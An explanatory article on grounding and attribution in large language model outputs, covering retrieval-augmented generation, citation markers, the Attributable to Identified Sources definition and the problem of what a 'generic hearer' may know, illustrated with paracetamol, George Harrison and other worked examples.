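# Grounding large language model outputs in authoritative sources: what attribution means and why it matters

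## Language models, sources and what grounding means

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to produce more text. Chatbots, AI search engines and many professional tools run on such models, and their users often want to know where a statement comes from. Grounding is the practice of basing a model's output on identified sources instead of on what the model retained from training. Attribution is narrower and links one generated statement to a source that supports it. Both address the problem that a model can write a sentence that no source supports but that looks just like a supported one. Someone in a hospital, or an analyst who tracks computer attacks, may act on such a sentence.

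### Writing from memory

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds.

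The probabilities come from training, which the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual token more probable in that context and the others less probable. GPT-3 and PaLM, both now old models, had more than 100 billion parameters and were trained this way on hundreds of billions of words.

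A language model's parametric memory is what it can state from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. A pharmacology textbook and a forum post both adjust the same parameters, and ordinary training doesn't record which text caused which adjustment. When the model later writes a dose, the probability of those tokens reflects how well they continue the text so far, and no separate score shows whether a document supports them. The model can generate a citation from memory in the same way, including a journal title, a year and a plausible surname.

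Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe language models as "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, they tested whether training could teach a model to identify its sources. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people, gave each document an identifier, and continued a model's training on the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then used a subset of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and add the identifier of the supporting document. The model still managed what they call reasonable attribution on documents outside that subset. However, it needed to see each document several times with its sentences shuffled, and it tied identifiers to the wrong facts when the software let neighbouring documents in a training batch mix. Each fact also appeared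 in exactly one document, unlike on the web.

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) continues the effort to make models cite their training documents from memory, partly because the retrieval method it uses for comparison needs about 130 times more input tokens per query. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) instead describes a way to move retrieved knowledge into parametric memory, by training an added component to shift a model's predictions towards those it makes with the evidence in its input. This removes the need for a lookup, but it also means that the model answers without a retrieved passage that a reader could check.

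### Fetching a source first, or finding one afterwards

The more common remedy is to leave the parameters alone and put documents in front of the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each. When a question arrived, a second program turned it into a vector as well, and a search found the passages whose vectors matched it best, typically five or ten. The system joined each passage to the question and passed the pair to a language model, which wrote the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

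$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where *z* runs over the *k* retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight of a passage, which grows with its match to the question. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer with that passage in view.

On a standard set of search-engine questions, the RAG system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for a much larger model that answered without retrieval. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues, one from RAG and one from the same base model without retrieval. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%. Replacing the Wikipedia index updated what the system could answer without retraining.

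A model that is given retrieved documents still draws on its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the right answer, their system still gave it 11.8% of the time. They also tracked which passage carried the most weight as the model wrote a clue about Hemingway. A passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* carried the most weight at the word "Sun", and then its influence faded. The base model completed the title when given only the opening words.

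Current products follow the same outline with a few changes. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes the sequence:

1. A user's question reaches the model with the search tool switched on.
2. The model determines whether a search would improve the answer.
3. If so, it writes one or more search queries and the system runs them.
4. The model processes the results and composes a response.
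5. The response comes back with citation markers that tie stretches of text to web addresses.

In Google's example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, and the search query is "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The answer has two sentences. One marker links characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page, and another links characters 57 to 124 to a page from UEFA, the governing body of European football. Each marker contains a type, a web address, a title and the two character positions. It has no field to record whether a person or program compared the page with the sentence.

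The markers are an addition to RAG, and a system can retrieve documents without ever showing which one goes with which sentence. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) make this point in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence. They found 126 approaches that bring in outside evidence at answer time and 25 that rely on parametric memory. Some papers use both, so the figures add up to more than 134. The 126 divide by how the evidence arrives:

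| Name in the survey | How the evidence arrives | Share of the 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-retrieval | A search runs first and the model answers with the results in view, as in RAG | 58% |
| In-context | The user supplies the text along with the question | 20% |
| Post-generation | The model answers first, then a search looks for sources for what it wrote | 18% |
| In-generation | The model determines while writing when it needs evidence, and fetches it then | 4% |

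These are shares of research papers, not of products in use, and they come from a literature search done in February 2025. The 4% figure is probably the most outdated, since a model that chooses when to search, as Google's does, is closer to that class than to classic RAG. The meaning of the class names also varies between papers. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "in-generation" for any model that writes citation markers as it generates text, regardless of when the search took place.

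Grounding is simplest when the user supplies the text. The citation feature of Anthropic's Claude models splits the user's documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question, and the model cites particular sentences in its answer. The user chooses all the documents, so there is no search step that could fail.

Answering first and adding citations afterwards does respectably in tests. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with citing while writing, using a small model with 8 billion parameters for nearly all the methods. On one question-answering set, the most elaborate cite-afterwards method produced 75% of the reference citations, and its cite-while-writing counterpart produced 37%. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but produced far fewer of the reference citations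 (27% against 74%). The fact-checking figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions, under which 94% correctness requires producing at least 88% of the reference citations, so the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their size. Retrieval mattered more than the timing of citations. Adding it raised the correctness of citing while writing on the fact-checking set from 27% to 77%.

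### Two older meanings of grounding

Google's *Grounding API* page defines grounding as the ability to "connect model output to verifiable sources of information". Researchers had long used the word in other senses, and still do.

One older meaning of grounding concerns how symbols come to be about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains words using other words, so the learner never connects the word for "horse" to a horse. Harnad thought that symbols had to be grounded in perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can connect with the world without perceptual grounding. Retrieval has no bearing on that dispute, since it only gives the model more text.

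The other meaning comes from the study of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. Grounding in this sense is the work people do together to establish the belief that they have both understood well enough "for current purposes". *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the word this way for people working with AI. One remark can also involve both older meanings. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), someone points at a flower in mid-conversation and says that it is a dahlia, which establishes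 what the speaker means and connects a new word to an object.

A chatbot can succeed at one sense of grounding and fail at another. Suppose a parent asks about a dose with a child in mind, and the chatbot gives the adult dose with an accurate citation. The answer rests on a source, but the parent and the chatbot have no common ground. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) complained in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that researchers in language technology were using "grounding" for any linking of text to data. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five senses and call the link to stored information "epistemic grounding". This sense is still a little too broad for citations, because they allow that the store might be a model's own parameters, which give a reader nothing to look up.

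### Four questions about one cited answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The chatbot replies, "Adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours," and a marker links the sentence to a hospital's patient leaflet.

A model writing from memory can cite a source that doesn't exist, such as a hospital leaflet that was never printed. Saxena and colleagues had two library experts check for citations that were invented or lay outside the reference collection. The experts found them at average rates of 41% when the model cited while writing and 37% when it cited afterwards. Those averages come mostly from one small model and include set-ups with no retrieval, so they are no guide to a current search product. Engineering can largely ensure that cited sources exist. Anthropic guarantees on its *Citations* page that citation markers are valid pointers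 into the documents the user provided. The guarantee doesn't cover relevance, so a marker can still point to a real sentence about something else.

A sentence is "attributable" to a source only if one could fairly put "According to this source" in front of it. Suppose a chatbot cites a leaflet for the statement that the limit for adults is 4 grams, but the leaflet sets that limit for adults who weigh 50 kilograms or more. A hurried reader would accept the citation, but on a strict reading the leaflet does not support the statement, because the chatbot dropped the weight condition.

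A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having used that source. The figure of 4 grams is common enough in writing about paracetamol that a model could produce it from parametric memory and then add a link to the leaflet. According to Khalifa and colleagues, a major limitation of RAG is that nothing guarantees the model relies on what the search returned. If a system answers first and searches afterwards, the source cannot have shaped the original sentence, however well it supports it. The user sees the same link whether or not the model used the source. The difference becomes visible when the hospital lowers its limit and the chatbot keeps giving the old one with a link to the new leaflet.

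An answer can be grounded in a source and still be wrong, because the source may be wrong. Suppose a printing error turned 4 grams into 6 in the leaflet, and the chatbot repeated the 6. The leaflet exists, it supports the statement and the model used it, but the answer is dangerous. A model can also state the correct limit and credit a leaflet that never existed. Chandu and colleagues noticed that most researchers who study linking text to data do not examine whether the source is correct. In their example, a person asks an automated assistant for the weather. The researchers treat the accuracy of the weather database as "axiomatic" and measure only whether the assistant retrieves the entry correctly, but a pharmacist checking the leaflet cannot assume that it is accurate.

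## When a sentence is attributable to a source

The paracetamol leaflet fails to support "the limit for adults is 4 grams" under a strict reading that goes back to a definition from Google Research. The definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), appears in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023). Its vocabulary is still in use. The automatic checker in *SEVA* (2026), for example, is given a claim and a source and asked whether the claim is "attributable to the source".

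By 2021 researchers had spent several years measuring unsupported text in different ways. To check sentences generated from tables, some used software to extract facts from the output and compare them with the data, and others asked people whether the output was faithful to the table. Some researchers who studied summaries used automatic questions and answers. In work on dialogue, researchers checked either whether a reply fitted the earlier conversation or whether it fitted some outside evidence. Rashkin and colleagues complained that terms and rating procedures changed from paper to paper, and that detailed instructions for raters were unavailable. This made it hard to compare a score for a summariser with a score for a chatbot. They wanted one definition for any kind of text and any kind of source, and they limited it to the relation between the two, leaving aside whether the text is true.

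### A sentence that stands on its own

The definition starts with an easy case, the standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time it belongs to. Rashkin and colleagues give examples about George Harrison of the Beatles. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition because anyone who knows today's date can work out what it means. "He was 25 years old" is not one, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not one either, because it leaves out the time it refers to. Adding "when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" supplies that time and makes the sentence a standalone proposition.

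Suppose a system produces a standalone proposition *s* at a time *t* and points to *P*, which is some part of a larger collection of sources. *P* could be a paragraph of Wikipedia, several paragraphs, or a few cells of a table. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer (an idealised ordinary reader) would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement

$$\text{"According to } P,\ s\text{"}$$

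where the hearer interprets *s* relative to *t*.

A stored answer can gain or lose support over time, even if nobody edits the answer or the source. George Harrison died on 29 November 2001. A paragraph with that date did not support the sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2010, but has supported it since the end of November 2016.

Rashkin and colleagues use a Wikipedia paragraph as *P* for the sentence about Harrison's age. The paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. It doesn't state his age in 1968, so a reader has to subtract the years and notice that his birthday fell before November. It is still fair to say that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, so the sentence is attributable to *P*.

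The reader has also supplied, without noticing, the knowledge that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. In a harder example, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the sentence gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first.

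### From a reply to a full sentence

Most sentences in a conversation depend on earlier ones for their meaning. In Rashkin and colleagues' main example, a user asks what Harrison's first solo album was, and the system names *Wonderwall Music* and gives its release date as November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". A reader has to work out who was 25, and when, before checking that reply against the Wikipedia paragraph.

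The answer lies in the linguistic context, which is the ordered list of all the sentences before the reply, together with who produced each one. The context lets a reader replace the reply with its explicature, a paraphrase that makes sense without the conversation and keeps the meaning. Linguists in a school called Relevance Theory introduced the term. To define it formally, let *c* be the context, consisting of the earlier sentences and the time *t*, and let *c̄* be the same context with the earlier sentences removed. The explicatures of a sentence *x*, written *E*(*c*, *x*), are the declarative sentences or questions that

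- a reader can interpret in *c̄*, and
- have the same truth-conditional meaning in *c̄* as *x* has in *c*.

The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true. *E*(*c*, *x*) is a set because there are usually several ways to write the same thing, but in practice one member can represent them all. "He was 25 years old" and the bare fragment "25 years old" both have the explicature "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out", even though the fragment has no subject or verb. The same idea also applies to a single word with a citation attached. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), an answer cites a document for the word "tallest", and the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

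Some of the same researchers had already studied this rewriting step. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) had annotators rewrite single sentences from Wikipedia so that they made sense alone. For a sentence beginning "Their best result thus far", the annotator had to add that it referred to the Croatia national football team's result in the FIFA World Cup. Of about 11,300 sentences in the training set, 31% needed no change, 60% needed edits, and annotators gave up on the other 9%. Results would probably be worse for other kinds of text. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after news and literary writing proved substantially harder in a pilot study, and they considered social media posts difficult too. Language models can now do the rewriting. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) includes instructions for a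 model to resolve ambiguities and fill in implicit information while keeping the sentence as close as possible to the original.

An explicature leaves out whatever a sentence merely suggests, a choice Choi and colleagues made deliberately. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was losing the 2018 final suggests "no", but the rewritten sentence doesn't have to preserve that answer. This means a citation can support a misleading sentence. If a source reports that all the patients in a trial recovered, a chatbot might cite it for the claim that some of them did. "Some" is literally true if all of them recovered, so the source supports the explicature, but most readers would conclude that other patients stayed ill. Rashkin and colleagues partly address this problem by instructing raters to count misleading wording as a failure, but the formal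 definition doesn't rule it out.

### The four conditions

With explicatures in place, the definition can cover any sentence *s* in a context *c*. The sentence is AIS if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in its context.
3. The explicature of *s* is a standalone proposition.
4. The generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)", interpreted at time *t*.

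"He was 25 years old" meets all of these conditions if the system shows the Wikipedia paragraph alongside it. The earlier turns make clear who "he" is and which moment the user meant. The explicature is a complete declarative sentence, and the two dates in the paragraph support it.

If the system leaves out the paragraph, the reply fails the first condition because the system has not identified a source, even though the reply is still true and a user could find a source for it in a minute. The condition only requires the system to provide *P*, not to have used *P* to write the reply.

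The second condition rules out a reply such as "the band was The Beatles" because the conversation contains no band for the phrase to refer to. "It was 25" also fails, since "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and 25 could be a count of anything. Such replies have no explicature, which Rashkin and colleagues write as *E*(*c*, *s*) = NULL, so they are never compared with a source.

Suppose the system adds, "Have you heard that album?" Its explicature, "Have you heard the album *Wonderwall Music*?", is clear, but the sentence fails the third condition because it is a question. Putting "According to this paragraph" in front of it doesn't produce anything a person could affirm or deny.

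The fourth condition is the one most people have in mind when they check a citation. An error in one of the paper's figures illustrates it. The system's first reply gives the release date as July 2006 instead of November 1968, so it would fail when checked against the Wikipedia paragraph. The later reply about Harrison's age would still pass, because its explicature mentions the album's release but not the wrong date.

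### Why nearly right counts as wrong

Rashkin and colleagues instructed raters to apply the test strictly. An output fails if its wording misleads, if it omits important context, or if it changes even slight details of the source. In one of their training examples, the answer is that the New York subway first opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The answer is true, since the subway opened in October 1904, but it fails because the source doesn't support "late". In another example, the answer lists six basketball players as having four All-Star awards each, but according to the source, only two of them have four and the rest have three. The checker in *SEVA* follows the same rule. In one of its examples, a claim about "500 participants from 12 countries" gets the label "Not Attributable" because the source mentions 8 nations, even though the 500 is correct.

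This strictness follows from the form of the test. "According to *P*" introduces a report of what is in *P*, and changing one detail makes the report false. A user who sees a single link after a sentence also cannot tell which part of the sentence it covers. Rashkin and colleagues borrow a standard from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, under which a journalist who paraphrases someone should consider whether that person would agree with the interpretation.

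Dropped context can do more damage than a wrong number because the resulting sentence reads smoothly. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) discusses a report in which management attributed a fall in profit to higher costs. Software that extracts only "higher costs caused declining profit" presents an interested party's explanation as an established fact. The rewriting step could introduce the same error. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* lists the link between a claim and the person who made it among the relations that may not make a sentence clearer. A rewriter built on that principle might fail to carry over "according to management" from an earlier sentence, and the checker would then test the wrong claim.

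Other researchers use looser standards. *Where did you get that?* (2025) tells raters to count a source sentence as support if it backs "some or all" of the information in a summary sentence. Raters record separately whether the source sentence refutes anything, so the answer about the six basketball players could count as both supported and refuted. This standard makes sense for an analyst who wants to find where part of a summary came from, especially since raters compare a summary sentence with only one source sentence and its neighbours. It is too weak for someone who plans to act on the answer, because a sentence with the right drug and the wrong dose would count as supported.

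### One sentence at a time, or the whole answer

The formal definition applies to single sentences, but Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge each output as a whole. They treated an output as unattributable if any span of it was unsupported. One of their examples is a three-sentence summary of a rugby match that Saracens lost 13–9 to Clermont. The article supports the score, the number of English-qualified forwards and the chairman's opinion of the salary cap. The summary still fails because it also names the stadium and calls the team "the sarries", and the article does neither.

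An all-or-nothing verdict loses information because a ten-sentence answer with one unsupported adjective is judged the same as a complete invention. Rashkin and colleagues accept that some uses call for finer measures. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) splits sentences into clauses. It divides a sentence about Barack Obama in 2010 into one statement that he was president and another that he had two children, and each can have its own source. The original definition already allows *P* to contain several passages, so the main benefit of splitting is that a reader can see which clause lacks support.

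But splitting can also hide errors. Two statements can each have support and still convey something false together, for instance if a summary puts events in the wrong order or a pronoun points to the wrong person. This is why Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge full summaries. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models sometimes combine verifiable facts about different people in one paragraph as if they were about the same person. Methods that check facts one by one overestimated how factual these paragraphs were. On a measure that accounts for these mix-ups, the scores of four widely used open-source models fell by more than 10%.

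Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, produced such errors on purpose. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split each into a sequence of events. A program shuffled the events to a set degree, and the model then wrote a new account in the shuffled order, without adding or removing anything. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. In the rearranged version, she goes out with John first, which seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

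Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic judges gave the correct summaries higher scores than the rearranged ones. On their scale, random guessing would score 50 and perfect separation 100. FactScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50.5. The same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so current models would probably score higher when judging the whole text. FactScore's result depends much less on the strength of the model, because a better model that checked each fact separately would still find that each one was true.

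Judging sentence by sentence, with explicatures, falls between these two methods because each explicature draws on the earlier sentences. If a reply mixes up two people with the same name, the explicature of "she won the prize" will name the person the previous sentence was about, and the source won't support it. Similarly, the explicature of "then he hit her" includes what happened before. But if only the arrangement of the sentences implies a false order, with no "then" or "after that", the explicatures may not contain it. For anything that tells a story, such as a patient's history or a timeline of a computer attack, it seems best to check each sentence to locate errors, then check the whole for errors that arise from how the sentences are combined.

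### Why an intuitive test

"Would an ordinary reader agree?" may seem a soft foundation for a measurement. Worledge and colleagues set out three alternatives. Under exact match, the words of the answer must appear word for word in the source. Under valid paraphrase, the answer, written as a full sentence, must restate something in the source without changing its truth conditions. Under textual entailment, the answer must follow logically from the source. Here is how four possible replies about Harrison would do against the Wikipedia paragraph:

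| Reply | Exact match | Valid paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "released in November 1968" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "his first solo record came out in November 1968" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "he was 25 years old" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "25" | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the last row, exact match rejects a good answer about Harrison's age but accepts a shorter version, only because the paragraph contains "25" in his birth date, 25 February. Worledge and colleagues do recommend exact match as part of an audit of whether a model has memorised its training text, where the exact wording matters. Valid paraphrase handles rewording well, but the paragraph never states Harrison's age, so there is nothing to paraphrase. A standard that excludes subtraction would reject many useful answers.

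Entailment gives the right result in every row if "logically" is read loosely. A strict proof that Harrison was 25 would need extra premises, including one about whose album "his" refers to. Strict logic would also count a source as supporting sentences that no reader would attribute to it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a leaflet that printed two different dose limits would support every sentence. To avoid this, Worledge and colleagues have to assume that sources don't contradict themselves. A necessary truth, such as a theorem of arithmetic, follows from any source, but it would be odd to write "According to the leaflet, seven is a prime number".

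In practice, people relax entailment when they apply it to ordinary language. Worledge and colleagues describe this relaxed form as approximate reasoning, done by people or by software trained on entailment judgements. It comes very close to the "according to" test, but the test has the advantage that it needs no training in logic and works equally well for a table, an article or a conversation. The test also resembles what users do when they click on a citation and check the sentence against the page.

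The test has no rule for settling disagreements. Two people can disagree about whether the film running times support the 558 minutes, and the definition gives them only an imagined reader and a level of confidence that somebody has to choose. Worledge and colleagues make that choice explicit by treating the standard as a replaceable function that scores each pair of statement and source, with a cut-off that the user sets. This makes it easier to see what a given system has measured, but it doesn't settle which function to use. For cited answers meant for human readers, the "according to" test is the most sensible one available.

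### What the definition leaves out

Questions and commands fall outside the definition. A reader can test the declarative sentence "Adults should not take more than 4 grams in 24 hours" against a leaflet, but the test doesn't apply to the command "Do not take more than 4 grams in 24 hours", although a patient would act on both in the same way. Questions can also contain claims, as "Why did the hospital lower its limit?" presupposes that the hospital lowered it. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that future work might test such presuppositions, or the declarative parts of a mixed sentence.

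Opinions are less clear-cut. One of the training examples is an answer that Louis XIV "was a very good person", with a source about how he expanded the palace of Versailles. The answer fails because the source contains no such opinion. If a biographer had written that Louis was a very good person, the answer would be attributable to the biography. A chatbot's small talk has no such source, so strict attribution would remove most of it. Rashkin and colleagues leave open how to evaluate systems that mix entertainment with information, and whether systems that blur the two should exist at all.

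Some declarative sentences hardly need a source of their own. *CiteEval* (2025) separates sentences that rest on retrieved passages from those that only rephrase the user's question and those that follow from earlier sentences in the answer, such as the sum of two figures already given. The definition treats all three the same, so a sentence that states the sum is attributable only if *P* supports it, and the system has to cite a source for both figures again.

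A sentence can also be attributable but of little use. When one system was asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, it listed the leading bands. The raters correctly marked this as attributable, because they were instructed to ignore relevance. They were also instructed to ignore whether the source was right.

Finally, the definition counts only the text of the conversation and the time as context. If a parent wants to know a child's dose but doesn't mention the child, a sentence about adults can still meet all four conditions.

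## The generic hearer, the judge in the definition

Under the definition, a generic hearer decides, with a chosen level of confidence, whether to affirm "According to *P*, *s*." This hearer is imaginary, so whoever applies the definition has to work out what such a hearer would conclude. The answer depends heavily on what the hearer already knows.

### Two strangers on a text channel

The definition needs a hearer because what a text conveys depends on how people understand it. Similarly, a sound is audible if a person with normal hearing would hear it, whether or not anyone is in the room. The hearer is generic because individual readers differ in ways that shouldn't affect the result. One may be tired, and another may badly want to hear that a medicine is safe. If the definition relied on a particular reader, the same sentence could pass with one and fail with another.

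Rashkin and colleagues imagine two generic speakers who exchange text, have no prior information about each other and share only the time. "It will reach 30 today" is unclear to the hearer, because 30 degrees is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit, and the hearer doesn't know which country the message comes from. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier sessions shares more context with that user. Rashkin and colleagues accept that richer settings such as this may need a richer notion of context.

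The two strangers can know a lot about the world, because the setting limits only what they know about each other. Both probably know that Paris is in France, and one of them might be a cardiologist.

The hearer affirms the whole statement "According to *P*, *s*", not *s* itself. A pharmacist who spots that the leaflet's limit of 6 grams is a misprint should still affirm that, according to the leaflet, the limit is 6 grams.

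The confidence level also applies to the whole statement, including the words "according to this text". *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) discusses a text that consists of the sentence "John entered a million-ticket raffle". A reader can be almost certain that John lost, but can be just as certain that the text doesn't convey this, so it would be wrong to write "According to this text, John lost". Lowering the confidence level to 60% wouldn't make that statement acceptable, because the level concerns how sure the hearer is of what the source conveys, not how probable it is that John lost.

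The choice of level matters more as answers get longer. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, the hearer is exactly 95% confident about each, and the doubts are independent. The probability that the source supports all 20 is then

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

At a level of 99% it is about 0.82. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to pass an output only if it was "clear" that every part followed directly from the source. They did not choose a number, so each rater has to decide what counts as clear.

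### Hard examples

In the film trilogy example, anyone can check that the running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes add up to 558. But the hearer also needs to know which films make up the trilogy, and has to guess that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, although longer editions exist. Rashkin and colleagues list the example as difficult and don't give a verdict.

Their pronoun example is easier to accept, although it also depends on background knowledge. To connect "his debut solo album" to George Harrison, a reader relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

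Names cause more trouble. In one of their test items, the passage says that "Adams" began reading law in 1756, and the system's reply attributes this to John Adams. The printed extract gives his full name only in a portrait caption, next to one for his wife, Abigail Smith Adams. The ordinary raters accepted the reply, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, rejected it. Anyone who knows some American history will be sure that the passage is about John, but they are relying partly on knowledge from outside the passage.

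If the source contains "the drug may reduce the risk of stroke" and the chatbot drops the hedge and writes "the drug reduces the risk of stroke", a hearer needs no special knowledge to see that the source doesn't support the sentence. But a cardiologist who has seen later trials in which the drug worked might wrongly accept it because they know it is true.

People who judge texts carefully do accept such changes. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes a contest for software that decides whether one text entails another. One of the texts reports that opponents of Canadian seal hunting say it endangers the species. The organisers ruled that this entails "Hunting endangers seal species". That sentence should fail the "according to" test, because the text presents the claim as the opponents' view. The organisers were stricter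 with a text saying that the Italian parliament "may approve" a law to let the exiled royal family return. They ruled that it did not entail that the family returns home.

Brand names are harder to judge. Suppose a source contains "Paracetamol does not cause drowsiness" and the chatbot writes "Tylenol does not cause drowsiness". Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen. A hearer who knows this will probably accept the sentence, but one who doesn't has to reject it. A pharmacist may also reject it, because the brand includes Tylenol PM, which contains a sedating antihistamine.

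In the last example, a trial found "no evidence of harm" and the chatbot writes that the drug is safe. Many ordinary readers would take these to mean the same thing. A statistician would ask how many patients took part. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 100 people has about a 90% chance of including no such case. The researchers' finding would still be accurate, but they never claimed that the drug is safe.

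### How much may the hearer know?

These examples lead to a general difficulty for the definition:

1. Unless a system copies its source, the hearer has to supply something to get from the source to the sentence.
2. A hearer with no background knowledge has nothing to supply, and so rejects ordinary inferences such as the one from "his debut solo album" to Harrison's album.
3. A hearer who may use everything they know accepts some sentences that the source does not carry.
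4. The definition doesn't fix how much the hearer knows.
5. So the definition alone doesn't determine which sentences are attributable.

A football summary illustrates the third premise. It placed the English club Blackpool at the bottom of its division, but the article it summarised never mentioned the club's position. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the journalist expected sports readers to know the standings already. A fan would accept the sentence, but the raters correctly marked it as not attributable.

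Let *K* be the background knowledge that the hearer may use. A statement *s* passes if *K* and the source *P* together establish it. If *K* is empty, little passes except copies and close paraphrases, and even those require the hearer to know English. If *K* already contains *s*, then *s* passes whatever *P* contains.

A hearer who knows very little will be too strict about some sentences and too lenient about others, so assuming less knowledge is not always the cautious choice. In the last two hard examples, the pharmacist and the statistician reject sentences that less informed readers accept. Adding premises never removes a conclusion in formal logic, but new information can remove one in ordinary inference. Korman and colleagues show this with a passage from the children's book *The Giving Tree*. A reader of "And the tree was happy" may infer that the tree was happy, but not after reading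 the next sentence, "But not really." Background knowledge can cancel an inference in the same way.

### Does strict reading solve the problem?

One reply is that raters don't need a theory of the hearer's knowledge, because their verdicts should be good enough in practice if they read strictly and work to a stated confidence level. Rashkin and colleagues took roughly this approach, instructing raters to apply the test "without making further assumptions beyond what is conveyed in the text".

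Taken literally, this instruction would exclude too much. Linking "his" to Harrison is an assumption, yet they count the sentence about Harrison's age as attributable. The instruction must allow some assumptions, but it doesn't specify which. They eventually added rules for particular kinds of case, such as whether a surname is enough to identify a person and whether a place name can stand alone if no other well-known place shares it. Such rules would help with recurring problems like the one in the Adams example, but not with the Tylenol example.

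Stating a confidence level helps with some of the examples. Most readers of the film running times have the same doubt about which editions the source means. A hearer who thinks there is a 90% chance that all three figures are theatrical will affirm the total if the required level is 80% and refuse if it is 95%. A stated level doesn't settle the brand name example, because hearers differ in what they know. Someone who knows that Tylenol is paracetamol will be nearly certain that the source covers it, while someone who has never heard of Tylenol will have no reason to think so, and they will disagree whether the level is 80% or 95%.

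Some evidence supports the reply. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini describe the first entailment contest in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), published by PASCAL, a European research network. Annotators could use common background knowledge and were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. Teams that later re-judged parts of the data agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. But the organisers had first discarded about a third of the examples, because two annotators disagreed or an organiser thought the case might be controversial. Common knowledge and a rough confidence level do seem to be enough for the clear cases, but chatbot users also encounter the kinds of cases the organisers discarded.

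A better rule would distinguish background knowledge that connects the source to the sentence from knowledge that replaces the source. A hearer who knows that three films make up a trilogy still needs the source to learn how long the trilogy is, and one who knows that Tylenol is paracetamol still needs it to learn whether the drug causes drowsiness. A fan who already knows the football standings doesn't need the article.

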